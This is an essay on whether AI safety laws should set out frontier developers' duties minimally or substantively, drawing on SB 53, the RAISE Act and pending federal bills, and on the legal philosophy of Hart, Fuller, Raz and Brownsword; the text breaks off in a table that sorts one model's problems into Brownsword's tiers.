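# Minimal and substantive specification of AI developers' safety duties

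## What it means to specify a safety duty minimally or substantively

AI safety laws aim to prevent severe harm by placing duties on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A legislator drafting such a law must decide how much of the protection to write down. Under minimal specification, the law requires only a few conditions that the legislator thinks necessary for safety, such as a published safety plan, and leaves the rest open. Under substantive specification, the law states the protections themselves as duties, such as particular tests, safeguards or limits. The minimal approach has a parallel in the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument that any lasting legal system needs a certain minimum content. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws already enacted in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks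 and incident reporting.

As of December 2026, the US Congress is considering versions of both approaches. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws (override them with federal law on the same matter). The bills differ in how many requirements for models and developers they write into the law. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would hold models to safety standards that the government sets, and the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

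### The main terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, but laws define the category differently. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. It reserves its heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York now uses the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The European Union's AI Act sets its computing threshold at a tenth of California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

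The disagreement is partly about the word "frontier". Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops in 2023, wrote that it can mean the current cutting edge, which moves, or any model above a fixed level of risk, which will eventually include models far behind the state of the art. They thought computing power was an attractive legal threshold because it is fairly easy to measure. But they expected developers near the threshold to adjust how they count it to stay below the limit, much as people split bank transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting requirement, and they warned that new methods might need less computing power. This matters for the choice between minimal and substantive law because even the best-drafted protection does not apply to a developer outside the definition.

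A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Leading developers wrote such documents before any law required them, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe the usual contents: the developer names the capabilities that would call for extra safeguards, commits to testing for them, specifies those safeguards, and promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot put the safeguards in place. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage, through one of several listed routes, such as expert-level help with a biological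 weapon.

A rule is a legal requirement whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts. A general standard is a requirement whose exact content people settle when they apply it. Schuett and colleagues, who call general standards "principles", illustrate the difference with driving. A limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule: the driver knows it in advance, and a speed camera can check it. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a general standard, so the driver has to interpret it first and an official judges the result case by case. (Technical standards such as ISO 27001, which covers information security, are something else: detailed specifications from a standard-setting body, often closer to rules in their content.)

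The general standard most often proposed for AI is a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others. What this duty requires depends almost entirely on what counts as reasonable. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to ask developers for proof of such steps.

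A contingent protection is one that the law does not require but that may result from what it does require. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a developer's description commits it to an outside test before every release, the public gains a protection that the statute does not require. A developer with a weaker description could skip the test and still comply with that requirement as worded.

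### How much the law demands, and how precisely

How much a duty demands is different from how precisely it is worded, though the two are easily confused. "Be safe" demands almost everything but doesn't specify what the developer must do. "Publish a document with these ten headings" specifies exactly what to produce, but it demands fairly little because a document with little content under each heading would comply. The table illustrates each combination with invented wording.

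| | Demands little | Demands much |
|---|---|---|
| **Imprecise** | "Give some thought to safety before releasing a model." | "Be safe." |
| **Precise** | "Publish a document with these ten headings." | "Release no model that scores above 20% on this named test of bioweapons knowledge." |

Some laws outside AI impose demanding duties in few words. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter on regulating high-hazard industries, cites the US workplace safety statute, which requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause applies to any machine or chemical that poses such a hazard, without listing them.

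Calls for a clearer law often come with calls for a lighter one, but the two need separate answers, as New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, shows. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 left the core transparency requirements largely intact, but Morrison Foerster points out that they also narrowed the group of developers with additional obligations. They cut the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million as well, which does not make the duties any clearer.

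Minimal and substantive specification do not fit the table exactly. A duty to keep models safe can be written in one line but still require a great deal of the developer. A duty to maintain "appropriate safeguards against misuse" is substantive because it names a protection, but the developer still has to work out what counts as appropriate. The ten-heading duty is also somewhat more demanding in California than it looks on its own, because SB 53 lists ten headings for the safety framework and also requires the developer to implement and comply with it. How much that demands depends heavily on what the developer chose to write in the framework.

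Bodies other than the legislature can also add precision later. Schuett and colleagues distinguish legislation, agency regulations and voluntary standards, each of which usually adds detail to the level above. They argue that calling a whole regime specific or vague oversimplifies, because the right level of detail varies by requirement and may change over time. They would keep a duty to test for dangerous capabilities fairly abstract for now, since the science is young, but make reporting duties quite specific, since governments know what information they want and companies have reasons to withhold it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services now has broad power to make rules under the amended act. The statute's text may therefore not settle how precise the law becomes.

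### One duty in four forms

Legislators also choose the form of a duty. The law can prescribe a means, require an outcome, require the company to manage the risk under its own plan, or require it to disclose what it does. A duty to protect model weights from theft, for example, could take any of these four forms.

Model weights are the numerical parameters, set during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies them effectively has the model. Schuett and colleagues explain that a thief can remove the developer's protections and use the model's capabilities for a fraction of what the training cost. The wordings below are invented.

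A duty that prescribes means might read, "The developer shall encrypt stored weights, require two employees to approve any transfer, and commission a penetration test every six months." An inspector can check all of this from system settings, transfer logs and the testers' reports, but cannot tell from compliance alone whether the measures would stop a well-funded foreign intelligence service. Legislators could draw on existing practice when choosing the measures. Toner and Fist judged security against model theft to be perhaps the closest to ready for regulation of the more demanding requirements their workshops discussed. They pointed to existing standards for secure software development and information security, along with penetration testing and programmes against insider threats.

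A law can require an outcome, such as "No unauthorised person shall obtain a copy of the weights", and let the developer choose the method. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds no record of a theft cannot tell whether security was good or a theft went unnoticed. The law could narrow the outcome to something testable, for instance that an accredited team must fail to copy the weights in a thirty-day attack. An inspector can observe that result directly, but it is weak evidence of security against attackers with better tools or more patience.

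A management-based duty might read: "The developer shall identify the ways in which someone could steal its weights, write a plan to prevent theft, follow the plan and review it every year." *Management-Based Regulation*, an early and influential account of the approach, defines it as one in which firms do their own planning and internal rule-making, while the government specifies neither the technology nor the result. An inspector can confirm that a plan exists, that it covers the required elements and that staff follow it. Judging whether the plan is any good takes expertise, and an inspector without it may end up checking only the paperwork.

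A disclosure duty might read, "The developer shall publish a description of how it protects its weights." The inspector compares the description with the developer's practice, so a developer with poor security complies if it describes that security truthfully. Such a duty relies on the hope that customers, investors, journalists or legislators will react to what is published, but they may have little to react to, because a detailed description of security measures would help attackers. SB 53 accordingly lets developers redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity, provided that they describe and justify the redactions as far as security concerns permit and keep the full text for five years.

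Real statutes mix the forms. The seventh of SB 53's ten headings covers cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The developer must publish its approach (a disclosure duty) and then follow it (a management-based duty). The statute does not prescribe encryption or any other specific measure.

Some scholars think that AI in general calls for management-based duties. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that fixed barriers like those along a road are unrealistic for AI. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) argues that no single set of prescriptions fits the wide range of risks from models that perform many different functions, and that performance standards and liability after the fact, normally the flexible options, run into problems of monitoring and enforcement. This argument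 is strong for the risks of a general-purpose model in use. It seems weaker for the theft of weights, where developers face broadly the same task and security specialists had relevant experience long before frontier AI. Even so, Schuett and colleagues place security only in the middle of their range from abstract to specific, because the controls depend on implementation details and attacks peculiar to AI systems are still poorly understood. A law could reasonably prescribe some means for securing weights and leave the testing of models to management-based duties.

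### Why meeting necessary conditions does not establish safety

A necessary condition is one that a result requires, though it may not be enough to produce that result. Driving a petrol car requires petrol, for example, but a full tank doesn't ensure that the brakes work. Few safety measures are strictly necessary, since an untested model might be harmless by luck. Legislators usually mean a condition without which nobody could be justified in relying on the model's safety.

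For AI, the measures necessary for safety fall far short of being sufficient. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an influential 2023 proposal by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, gives two reasons. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and stay hidden without intensive testing, and researchers have repeatedly drawn new capabilities out of existing models through fine-tuning, added tools and better prompts. Second, safeguards fail, because users have found ways around models' refusals and a developer often cannot see the context that separates a harmful request from a harmless one. Robustly safe deployment is therefore hard even with the best available safeguards. Critics of heavy regulation accept part of this. The Mercatus Center says the limits of laboratory testing make it impossible to certify a model as free of risk before deployment, and treats that as a reason not to demand such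 certificates.

A necessary condition for safety can reduce the number of unsafe releases without eliminating them. Suppose that developers plan to release 100 models, 10 of them unsafe, and that the law imposes one condition, such as a documented test for dangerous capabilities. All 90 safe models meet it, and so do 6 of the unsafe ones. The law stops 4 unsafe releases and no safe ones, but 6 of the 96 released models are still unsafe, so the unsafe share falls only from 10% to 6.25%.

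If all the safe releases also meet a second condition, and half of the remaining 6 unsafe ones pass it, 3 unsafe releases are left among 93, or about 3.2%. In general, if a fraction *f* of the 10 unsafe releases passes everything the law requires, the unsafe share is 10*f* / (90 + 10*f*). To get below 1%, *f* has to fall to about 0.09, so the conditions together must stop roughly nine in ten unsafe releases.

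The second condition helped because it caught releases that the first had let through. If it had caught only the 4 that the first already stopped, the unsafe share would have stayed at 6.25%. The example also assumes that both conditions are necessary. Suppose that 9 of the 90 safe releases fail the first condition, perhaps because it requires a test that makes no sense for their design. Then 81 safe and 6 unsafe releases pass, so the unsafe share is 6.9% and the law has kept 9 safe models off the market.

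Other protections would have to catch the unsafe releases that still pass. Some of those protections may matter more than others. A securing protection is one without which a condition that the law requires would not be met in practice. An independent check on whether the documented test took place might be one. Legislators have to decide about such protections with incomplete knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, calls this an evidence dilemma, because early action may entrench policies that do not work and delay may leave society exposed to serious risks.

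The case for a minimal law therefore depends on three questions that evidence can help answer. Which conditions are necessary for safety? If developers must meet those conditions, will they adopt the other protections for their own reasons? If not, who fills the gaps: the developer, an outside auditor, a regulator, or a court after the harm has happened?

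## Legal philosophy: how little content law can have

Legal philosophers have long asked which rules a legal system must contain. H. L. A. Hart, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, gave the best-known modern answer. He sketched it in a few pages of *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) and developed it more fully in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

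Legal positivists hold that whether a rule is law is a separate question from whether it is good. On this view, a cruel statute is law if a parliament passes it in the proper form, though people may have strong reason to disobey it. Classical natural law theorists held that human law is valid only if it conforms to principles that reason can discover. Hart defended positivism but thought natural law theory contained a modest truth. Classical theorists had started from ambitious and disputed ideas of what human life is for, such as cultivating the intellect (Aristotle) or knowing God (Aquinas). Hart followed Hobbes and Hume in starting from the claim, much harder to dispute, that most people, most of the time, want to go on living.

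Given that aim, a few obvious facts about people and their surroundings are a reason for law to include certain rules, which Hart called the "minimum content of natural law". Without these rules, people would have no reason to obey any of the law's rules voluntarily, and unless some people obeyed voluntarily, nobody could coerce the rest.

### Five facts and the rules they support

People can injure and kill each other, and occasionally want to. This vulnerability is a reason for rules against violence, which are mostly prohibitions. Hart asked what point any other rules could have for beings like us if we lacked these.

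People are also roughly equal. They differ in strength, and even more in intellect, but nobody can dominate everyone else for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep. Mutual restraint and compromise therefore make sense for everyone. Hart contrasted this with international relations, where states differ so much in power that organised sanctions had been impossible for centuries, and international law had kept to matters that did not touch "vital" interests.

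Human altruism is limited, and people are somewhere between angels and devils, so rules of restraint are both necessary and workable. Angels would not need such rules because they would never be tempted to hurt anyone, and devils bent on destruction at any cost to themselves would ignore them.

Food, clothing and shelter are also scarce and take work to produce. Crops will not survive if anyone may walk over the field or take the harvest, so a society needs some form of property, though Hart noted that it need not be individual property. All but the smallest groups also divide their labour, so their members need ways to change who owes what to whom. Rules on sale and exchange help them do this, as do rules on promises, which let people make themselves liable, by speaking or writing, to blame or punishment if they break their word.

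Finally, people have limited understanding and strength of will. Most can see that the rules help them, but some will try to benefit from other people's restraint without restraining themselves. Hart thought that any society larger than a small, close-knit group therefore needs sanctions, mainly to assure people who would obey anyway that they will not lose out to those who don't. He called this "voluntary co-operation in a coercive system". A developer that would willingly hold back a dangerous model, but only if its competitors had to do the same, is in much the same position.

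Hart distinguished these reasons from causes. Perhaps, for example, no society can sustain a legal code unless families feed and raise young children in certain ways. Raising children in those ways would then be a necessary condition of law, but not anyone's reason for having a rule against killing, and psychologists or sociologists would have to discover the connection by observation. Most claims about what AI safety requires are causal in this sense. The claim that developers will miss dangerous capabilities unless outsiders test their models is a prediction about how organisations behave, and we can't settle it by reflecting on obvious facts.

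### What "natural necessity" means

Hart treated the claim that legal systems have rules against violence and theft as a "natural necessity", a category he proposed between definitions and statements of what merely happens to be so. Statements in this category are true as long as human beings and their world keep their main features. The claim is not true by definition, because people may use the word "law" as they like, and they already use it for international law, which has no central sanctions. But it also seems too weak to say that most legal systems just happen to have these rules.

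In the earlier article, Hart imagined that people had impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, and could extract food from the air. Such creatures would have little reason to ban violence or to have property rules that let food grow until someone eats it. These rules would lose the special status they have for us.

One way to test a claim of necessity is to name the fact it depends on and ask whether the claim would still hold if that fact were false. For instance, the claim that a safety law must require security for model weights depends on the fact that a thief can use stolen weights. If developers could make stolen weights useless, this reason for the requirement would disappear.

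Hart's argument relies on the aim of survival, which nearly everyone shares. People's other aims for society vary and conflict so much that he doubted anyone could derive much more necessary content for law from them.

### A system can last without protecting everyone

Some members of a society must receive the minimum protections, but Hart denied that all of them must. In *Laws and Morals*, he argues that officials can coerce people only if enough others voluntarily accept the system and help to run it. Those who cooperate then have power over everyone else. They can use it only against wrongdoers, who selfishly break the rules while enjoying their protection, or they can use it to hold down a whole group that receives no protection.

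How large that group can be depends on the weapons, solidarity and discipline of the people on top, and on how far the people below can organise. As an invented example, 40 armed and organised people might hold down 60 who are neither. The system meets Hart's minimum if the 40 protect one another. Hart had real cases in mind, including slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa. In the 1958 article, Hart wrote that a legal system might apply hideously oppressive laws with perfect impartiality and deny a vast slave population any protection from violence and theft. The rules would become "a set of meaningless taboos" only if they protected nobody, not even the slave owners.

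Hart did not defend legal systems that leave some people unprotected. He wrote that those people have no reason to obey except fear and "every moral reason to revolt". According to *Laws and Morals*, a fair system that looks after everyone's vital interests may keep the allegiance of most people most of the time, while one that serves only a dominant group may become steadily more repressive and face a constant threat of upheaval. But unjust systems have lasted a long time. Hart thought that the move from simple custom to legislatures, courts and police made law more certain, more efficient and easier to change, but also made it easier for rulers to oppress people whose support they don't need.

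A lasting legal system must provide some protection, but who receives it is contingent on who has the power to withhold cooperation. A frontier AI law needs the cooperation of developers, their staff and the officials who enforce it. It could run smoothly for all of them, with every document filed on time, and still do little for the people a misused model would hurt. The philosopher Henry Shue and the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued that some protections are not optional in this way, because the basic conditions for rights and democracy fail without them.

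### Whether the minimum is logically necessary

Some philosophers think Hart conceded too little to natural law. In *The Minimum Content of Natural Law*, Skubik argued that the minimum is logically necessary and does not depend just on how people happen to be. Skubik changed one of Hart's five facts at a time, held the others constant, and asked whether anyone would still have a reason to want law.

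Skubik countered the land crab example with one about tortoises from the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Tortoises cannot kill or hurt one another, but they can surround a tortoise and stop it from going anywhere, which harms its interests without harming its body. They would therefore have reason to adopt rules about obstruction, even if they had no use for rules about killing. Angels would also need some law, since someone with perfect intentions can still cause harm by mistake, and the angels would want a way to compensate the victim. Property would still matter even if resources were unlimited, because someone who has carved a bowl wants that particular bowl, however much wood there is.

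Extreme scarcity is the hardest case. In 1884 Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens, adrift in a lifeboat after their yacht sank, killed and ate the ship's boy, Richard Parker, to survive. An English court rejected their defence of necessity and sentenced them to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. Skubik doubted the view that law doesn't apply when ordinary society has broken down this completely, since the sailors had brought ideas of fairness into the boat, including the custom of drawing lots. People who had only ever known such scarcity might never develop rules, but Skubik saw no logical reason why they couldn't.

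On this account, law is possible and necessary wherever beings who live together have interests that others can damage, feel at least a little concern for one another, and can understand and follow rules to some degree. Skubik then concluded that an unjust law is no law at all.

The tortoises show that the crab example proves less than it seems to. Hart had been more careful in 1961, claiming only that one obvious reason for the ban on killing would vanish. But Skubik's necessity is conditional too. It holds for beings with vulnerable interests, while Hart's holds for beings with vulnerable bodies, so the main difference is that Skubik's condition is broader. Skubik's conclusion about unjust law needs a further step, from protecting someone's interests to protecting everyone's. Skubik argued that people without reciprocal protection can see the system only as effective force. Hart, who said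 that the oppressed may find nothing in the system to command their loyalty, could agree and still point out that the system lasts. Skubik may have shown that more kinds of society need law, but not that law has to protect everyone in them.

### Fuller's reply: the demands of making law

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, answered Hart in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review*. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) looked for law's necessary moral element in the work of making law. He imagined an absolute monarch who is entirely selfish and forgetful. The monarch backs his commands with promises of reward and threats of punishment but never checks who has obeyed, so he regularly punishes loyal subjects and rewards disobedient ones. He can't achieve even his selfish aims. If he then starts to keep track but phrases his orders so lazily that nobody can tell what he wants,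 he fails again. To have anything like a legal system, he must accept some restraints on how he rules.

Fuller called these restraints the internal morality of law. The monarch cannot create them by decree, since a command to himself to do better would be as futile as his other commands. Fuller concluded that a legal system exists to a greater or lesser degree. Hart had treated Nazi law as law, however evil, but Fuller thought one should first ask how much of a legal system had survived under the Nazis.

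*The Morality of Law* (Fuller, 1969; first published 1964) turns the parable into eight requirements. The examples of failure below are invented and use a speed limit.

| Requirement | How a lawmaker could fail it |
|---|---|
| Generality | Officials decide case by case who drove too fast, without any limit. |
| Publicity | A limit exists, but the government keeps it secret. |
| No retroactive rules | The legislature lowers the limit today and fines people for last week's driving. |
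| Clarity | Signs read "Maintain category B velocity", and nobody knows what that means. |
| No contradictions | One law forbids driving above 40 mph on a road where another forbids driving below 50. |
| Possibility of compliance | Drivers travelling at 60 mph must be able to stop within one foot. |
| Constancy over time | The limit changes every few hours. |
| Official action that matches the declared rule | Police fine drivers who kept to the limit. |

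Fuller thought that total failure on any one of these leaves a society without a legal system. Partial failure is common, and a legislator often has to accept a little of one kind to avoid more of another. None of the eight concerns the law's purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law* therefore classes Fuller as a "procedural" naturalist, who denies that there are necessary moral limits on law's content.

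*The Morality of Law* also defends a legal floor. It separates a morality of duty, the basic rules that social life requires, from a morality of aspiration, which concerns human excellence. Fuller borrowed Adam Smith's comparison of duties to the rules of grammar and aspirations to a critic's advice on writing beautifully. Law can enforce only duties. It can create conditions that are necessary for a good life but not sufficient for one. People can recognise what is plainly bad without agreeing on what would be perfect, just as someone whose workmate asks for a hammer knows not to hand over a screwdriver, whatever the job is. Legislators could likewise forbid plainly reckless AI development without a theory of perfect safety. They would still have to decide where duty ends, and Fuller described the whole field of moral argument as a struggle over where to draw that line.

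In the 1958 article, Fuller also gave advice on drafting a constitution that comes close to a case for minimal specification. He wrote that a constitution should set up basic procedures, keep substantive limits on government to a minimum, and pursue substantive aims through procedure where it can. He reasoned that people who have to act in the right way will generally do the right things. He believed that good aims fit together more easily than evil ones, so having to explain and justify decisions tends to improve them. Fuller admitted that this belief might seem naive and offered no evidence for it. Laws that require AI developers to publish and explain their safety plans rely on a similar hope.

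### How much the eight requirements rule out

Hart accepted that rules can guide conduct only if they are intelligible, within most people's power to obey and generally not retroactive. He was willing to call this a necessary connection between law and morality, but added that it is "unfortunately compatible with very great iniquity". In a 1965 review of Fuller's book, he pointed out that poisoning also has principles, such as avoiding poisons that make the victim vomit. Following them makes a poisoner more effective, but nobody would call them a morality.

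Fuller disputed the common assumption that South Africa's government combined strict legality with brutal laws. He thought that its race laws departed badly from legality, because nobody could define race with any precision, and a legislator who cannot define the target of a law will struggle to write the law clearly. This is a good point about racial classification, but it does not cover every injustice. A statute that barred everyone born in March from hospital treatment could meet all eight requirements. Fuller may be right that tyrants tend to prefer secrecy and vagueness, but oppressive laws can still be clear and public.

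Fuller also doubted Hart's starting point, that survival is the central human aim. He quoted Aquinas's remark that a captain whose highest duty was to preserve the ship would keep it in port forever. Fuller proposed a different central aim, which was to keep open the channels through which people communicate what they perceive, feel and want.

A richer aim would make more legal content necessary, but fewer people would share it. Hart chose survival because almost nobody rejects it. Drafters of AI laws face the same trade-off. Legislators can probably agree that a model should not help anyone kill fifty people, and that aim supports a short list of duties. They could derive a much longer list from the aim that AI should benefit society, but they would disagree about the aim.

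### Formal and substantive ideas of the rule of law

A closely related dispute concerns what people mean when they praise a country for having the rule of law. They must mean more than that its officials obey the law, because, as *The Rule of Law and its Limits* points out in discussing the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, an official who acts without legal authority has simply broken the law.

On a formal view, the rule of law concerns the form of laws and the procedures for applying them. Raz originally compared it to the sharpness of a knife, which serves bad ends as well as good ones. According to Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018), a law blog post, his tests included whether laws are clear, open and stable, whether courts are independent and whether the executive stays within its legal powers. Raz later moved some way from this position, concluding that the rule of law tends to ensure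 that a government acts with the manifest intention of serving the people it governs, even if it honestly misjudges how.

On a substantive view, a state must also respect certain rights. Tom Bingham, a senior British judge, defended this position in *The Rule of Law* (2010). He thought that a state that savagely persecutes part of its population does not observe the rule of law, even if the persecution is carried out under detailed and scrupulously applied statutes. Ronald Dworkin had earlier argued that the rules in the public rule book must capture people's moral rights as well as be enforced.

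Raz and Bingham would both condemn the persecution, so their dispute is partly about words. The formal view has the advantage of separating two complaints that need different remedies. A critic can say that a statute is too vague to follow, or that it is clear but protects too few people. The substantive view stops governments from claiming credit for being cruel in an orderly way. The formal view seems more useful for judging a safety statute, provided that nobody mistakes a well-drafted law for an adequate one.

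In *Process and Substance as Aspects of the Public Law Form*, David Dyzenhaus (2015) rejects a sharp division between law's form and its content, arguing that the form conditions the content. When a government turns a political programme into the explicit terms of a statute, the policy becomes a public standard. Fuller's principles then apply to it, and individuals can bring claims of right that courts decide on legal principle. Dyzenhaus calls this gain a kind of "legal surplus value".

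Suppose a government privately urges developers to be careful with models with extensive knowledge of biology. Nobody outside the conversation can hold anyone to that. If a statute makes the same policy a duty, people can argue in public about what it means, and officials have to apply it consistently. So even a minimal statute can do more than legislators intended, though how much more depends on who can bring a claim, which legislators can restrict. Public standards can also be bad, so the argument weakens but does not refute Hart's point about iniquity.

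### Two AI duties against Fuller's list

Fuller's requirements are a practical check on the drafting of AI duties. One such duty might read, "A frontier developer shall take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from its models." It is general and public, developers can comply with it, and its wording could stay the same for decades. It is weakest on clarity, because a developer cannot tell from the text whether reasonable care means a week of testing or three months, or whether outsiders must do some of it.

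Vagueness of this kind isn't always a defect. Fuller thought that the best way for lawmakers to be clear is sometimes to borrow standards from ordinary life, and that false precision can do more damage than honest vagueness. "Reasonable care" works tolerably well on the roads because most jurors know roughly how a careful driver behaves, but few people know how a careful frontier developer behaves, and developers themselves disagree. Industry practice and official guidance may gradually supply a standard. Until then, a developer may learn what the duty required only when a court decides a case after the harm, which is also in tension with the requirement that rules not be retroactive. Meanwhile, much depends on the officials who apply the duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, some writers think official discretion is incompatible with the rule of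 law, while others think its compatibility depends on how the law frames and authorises it.

A technical rule would be much clearer, such as "No developer shall release a model that scores above 20% on the current version of this named test." But suppose the regulator revises the test every three months because models change fast. A developer that needs nine months to train and prepare a model would face about three revisions in that time, and a model that would have complied at the start might fail at the end. Fuller saw frequent changes in the law as closely related to retroactive laws, since both upset plans that people made in reliance on the old rule. The regulator could let developers use the version in force when training began, but then it would be judging new models by a test it had already replaced.

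In a fast-moving field, clarity and constancy conflict because more detailed rules need revision sooner. A management-based duty eases the conflict, since the statute can stay the same while the developer updates its own plan. Fuller's list also has a gap, because a duty to publish a safety document under ten headings could satisfy all eight requirements even if every document were nearly empty.

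Hart's argument also leaves open what a good statute should say, because it explains only what any lasting legal system contains. California had a lasting legal system before it passed SB 53, with laws against violence and theft and rules for enforcing contracts, and it would still have one if it repealed the act. A short AI law might last for decades only because the people who run it are content, even if it does little to protect anyone else. Legislators can borrow Hart's method of reasoning from a shared aim and stated facts to a necessary rule, as Roger Brownsword does for technology when he ranks regulators' responsibilities in three tiers. But they need a more specific aim than survival, and they have to rely on facts that are not truisms, such as how developers test models or respond to penalties.

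## Necessary conditions as a model for regulating technology

Roger Brownsword, a legal scholar at King's College London and Bournemouth University, thinks regulators rely too heavily on balancing interests. Brownsword's *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies* (2021) gives the example of a report on prenatal testing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. The council weighed pregnant women's interest in informed choice against the interests of disabled people and future children in fair treatment, and recommended a fairly restrictive approach. It consulted widely and reasoned carefully, but it could have done both equally well and recommended a much more permissive approach, and nobody could have shown that either recommendation was wrong.

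A later report by the council, on genome editing, considered whether the technology might inadvertently lead to human extinction. Brownsword doesn't think regulators should weigh that possibility along with everything else. He proposes that they rank their responsibilities before doing any balancing.

### Three tiers of responsibility

Brownsword ranks regulators' responsibilities in three tiers. Regulators must first protect the conditions that any human community needs, which Brownsword calls "the commons". They must then respect the fundamental values that make their own community what it is, and finally seek an acceptable balance among people's legitimate interests. The first tier is non-negotiable and applies everywhere. Brownsword calls the other two contingent because their content depends on what each community values. A higher tier always takes priority, so a lower one decides between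 options only when they are equal on the higher tiers.

*Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) describes three parts of the commons: the conditions for human existence, for agency (choosing and pursuing one's own purposes) and for moral agency. To exist, people need oxygen, food, water, shelter, protection from contagious disease and assault, and whatever medical treatment is available when they are ill. To act as agents, they also need some self-esteem, some trust in other people and enough predictability to make plans. The citizens of Orwell's *1984* are alive but have lost these conditions for agency.

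Moral agency requires that people can work out what is right and do it because it is right. Brownsword borrows an example from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagined an Athens whose laws steer the citizens so smoothly that they almost never do wrong. These citizens can't explain why their actions are good, so Brownsword doesn't count them as moral beings.

Communities differ in the second tier even when they use the same words. Many countries say they are committed to human dignity, but some take this to mean supporting individual choice, while others take it to forbid treating human life as a commodity, so their laws on embryos and the end of life differ. The third tier covers more routine disputes, such as whether an online platform should be liable for illegal content its users post. Most legal systems protect the platform until it knows about the content. Brownsword accepts any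 balance in this tier that a rational regulator could adopt in good faith after an open public debate.

### Gewirth's argument from action

Brownsword's claim that nobody can reasonably reject the first tier owes much to the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from the fact that people act for purposes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

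1. I act for a purpose I have chosen, so I must think the purpose is worth pursuing.
2. I can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and a basic level of well-being.
3. I must therefore value my freedom and well-being, whatever my purposes are.
4. I must claim a right to them, which means that other people should not take them away.
5. My only ground for this claim is that I am an agent, so I must accept the same claim from every other agent.

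Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires all agents to respect one another's rights to the conditions that agency needs.

The fourth step is probably the most disputed. A selfish person could say, "I need water and will fight anyone who takes it," without claiming that anyone has a duty not to take it. Gewirth's defenders reply that this person must then accept that others may take the water, which contradicts their own judgement that it is indispensable.

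Brownsword's case for the commons doesn't need that step. In 2019 he argued that any agent has practical reasons to treat these conditions as special, and that agents who reason impartially will see that everyone has a stake in them. A critic of Gewirth could accept this argument, but it assumes that agents are willing to be impartial, whereas Gewirth had hoped to prove that every agent must be. Without that proof, it is harder to argue that the first tier binds people who don't care about anyone else.

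In *The Concept of Human Rights in the UDHR*, Beyleveld and Pattinson argue that the idea of human rights in the Universal Declaration of 1948 presupposes Gewirth's principle. If so, a government that endorses the declaration has committed itself to the principle, even if the five steps would not convince a determined sceptic.

### How the argument differs from Hart's

Hart and Brownsword both start from plain facts about people. Lucy's *Law School 2061*, a review of two of Brownsword's books, traces the three responsibilities to finite resources, a planet that needs stewardship and "truisms about humankind", including that people can act as agents and value doing so. Finite resources are also among Hart's five facts.

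Hart then adds survival as an aim, while Brownsword adds survival, agency and moral agency. Both infer from the facts and their aims that some protections are necessary. Hart uses this inference to explain what a lasting legal system contains, while Brownsword uses it to tell regulators what to protect. On Brownsword's view, a government that neglects the commons has therefore failed in its duty, even if its legal system lasts for centuries.

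Hart's and Brownsword's minimums also differ on who must receive protection. A slave-owning society can meet Hart's minimum but not Brownsword's, under which every human agent has a stake in the commons. Brownsword's is therefore the better guide for safety law, which must also protect outsiders.

But fewer people share Brownsword's aim. A religious community that prizes obedience would agree that its members need food and protection from violence, but might still reject the idea that everyone should choose their own ends. Brownsword's 2019 article dismisses any such view as implausible today, but a community that held it would have little reason to accept that assertion.

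### One model and three complaints

Suppose a developer wants to release a model with three problems. It can give expert help to a novice trying to make a contagious pathogen, it sometimes reproduces patients' medical records from its training data, and the developer trained it on novels without paying their authors. The table shows one way to apply the tiers.

| Problem | Tier | Fixed for every community | Left to each community |
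|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a pathogen | First | Nobody may release the model while it poses this threat. | How to remove the threat and who checks |
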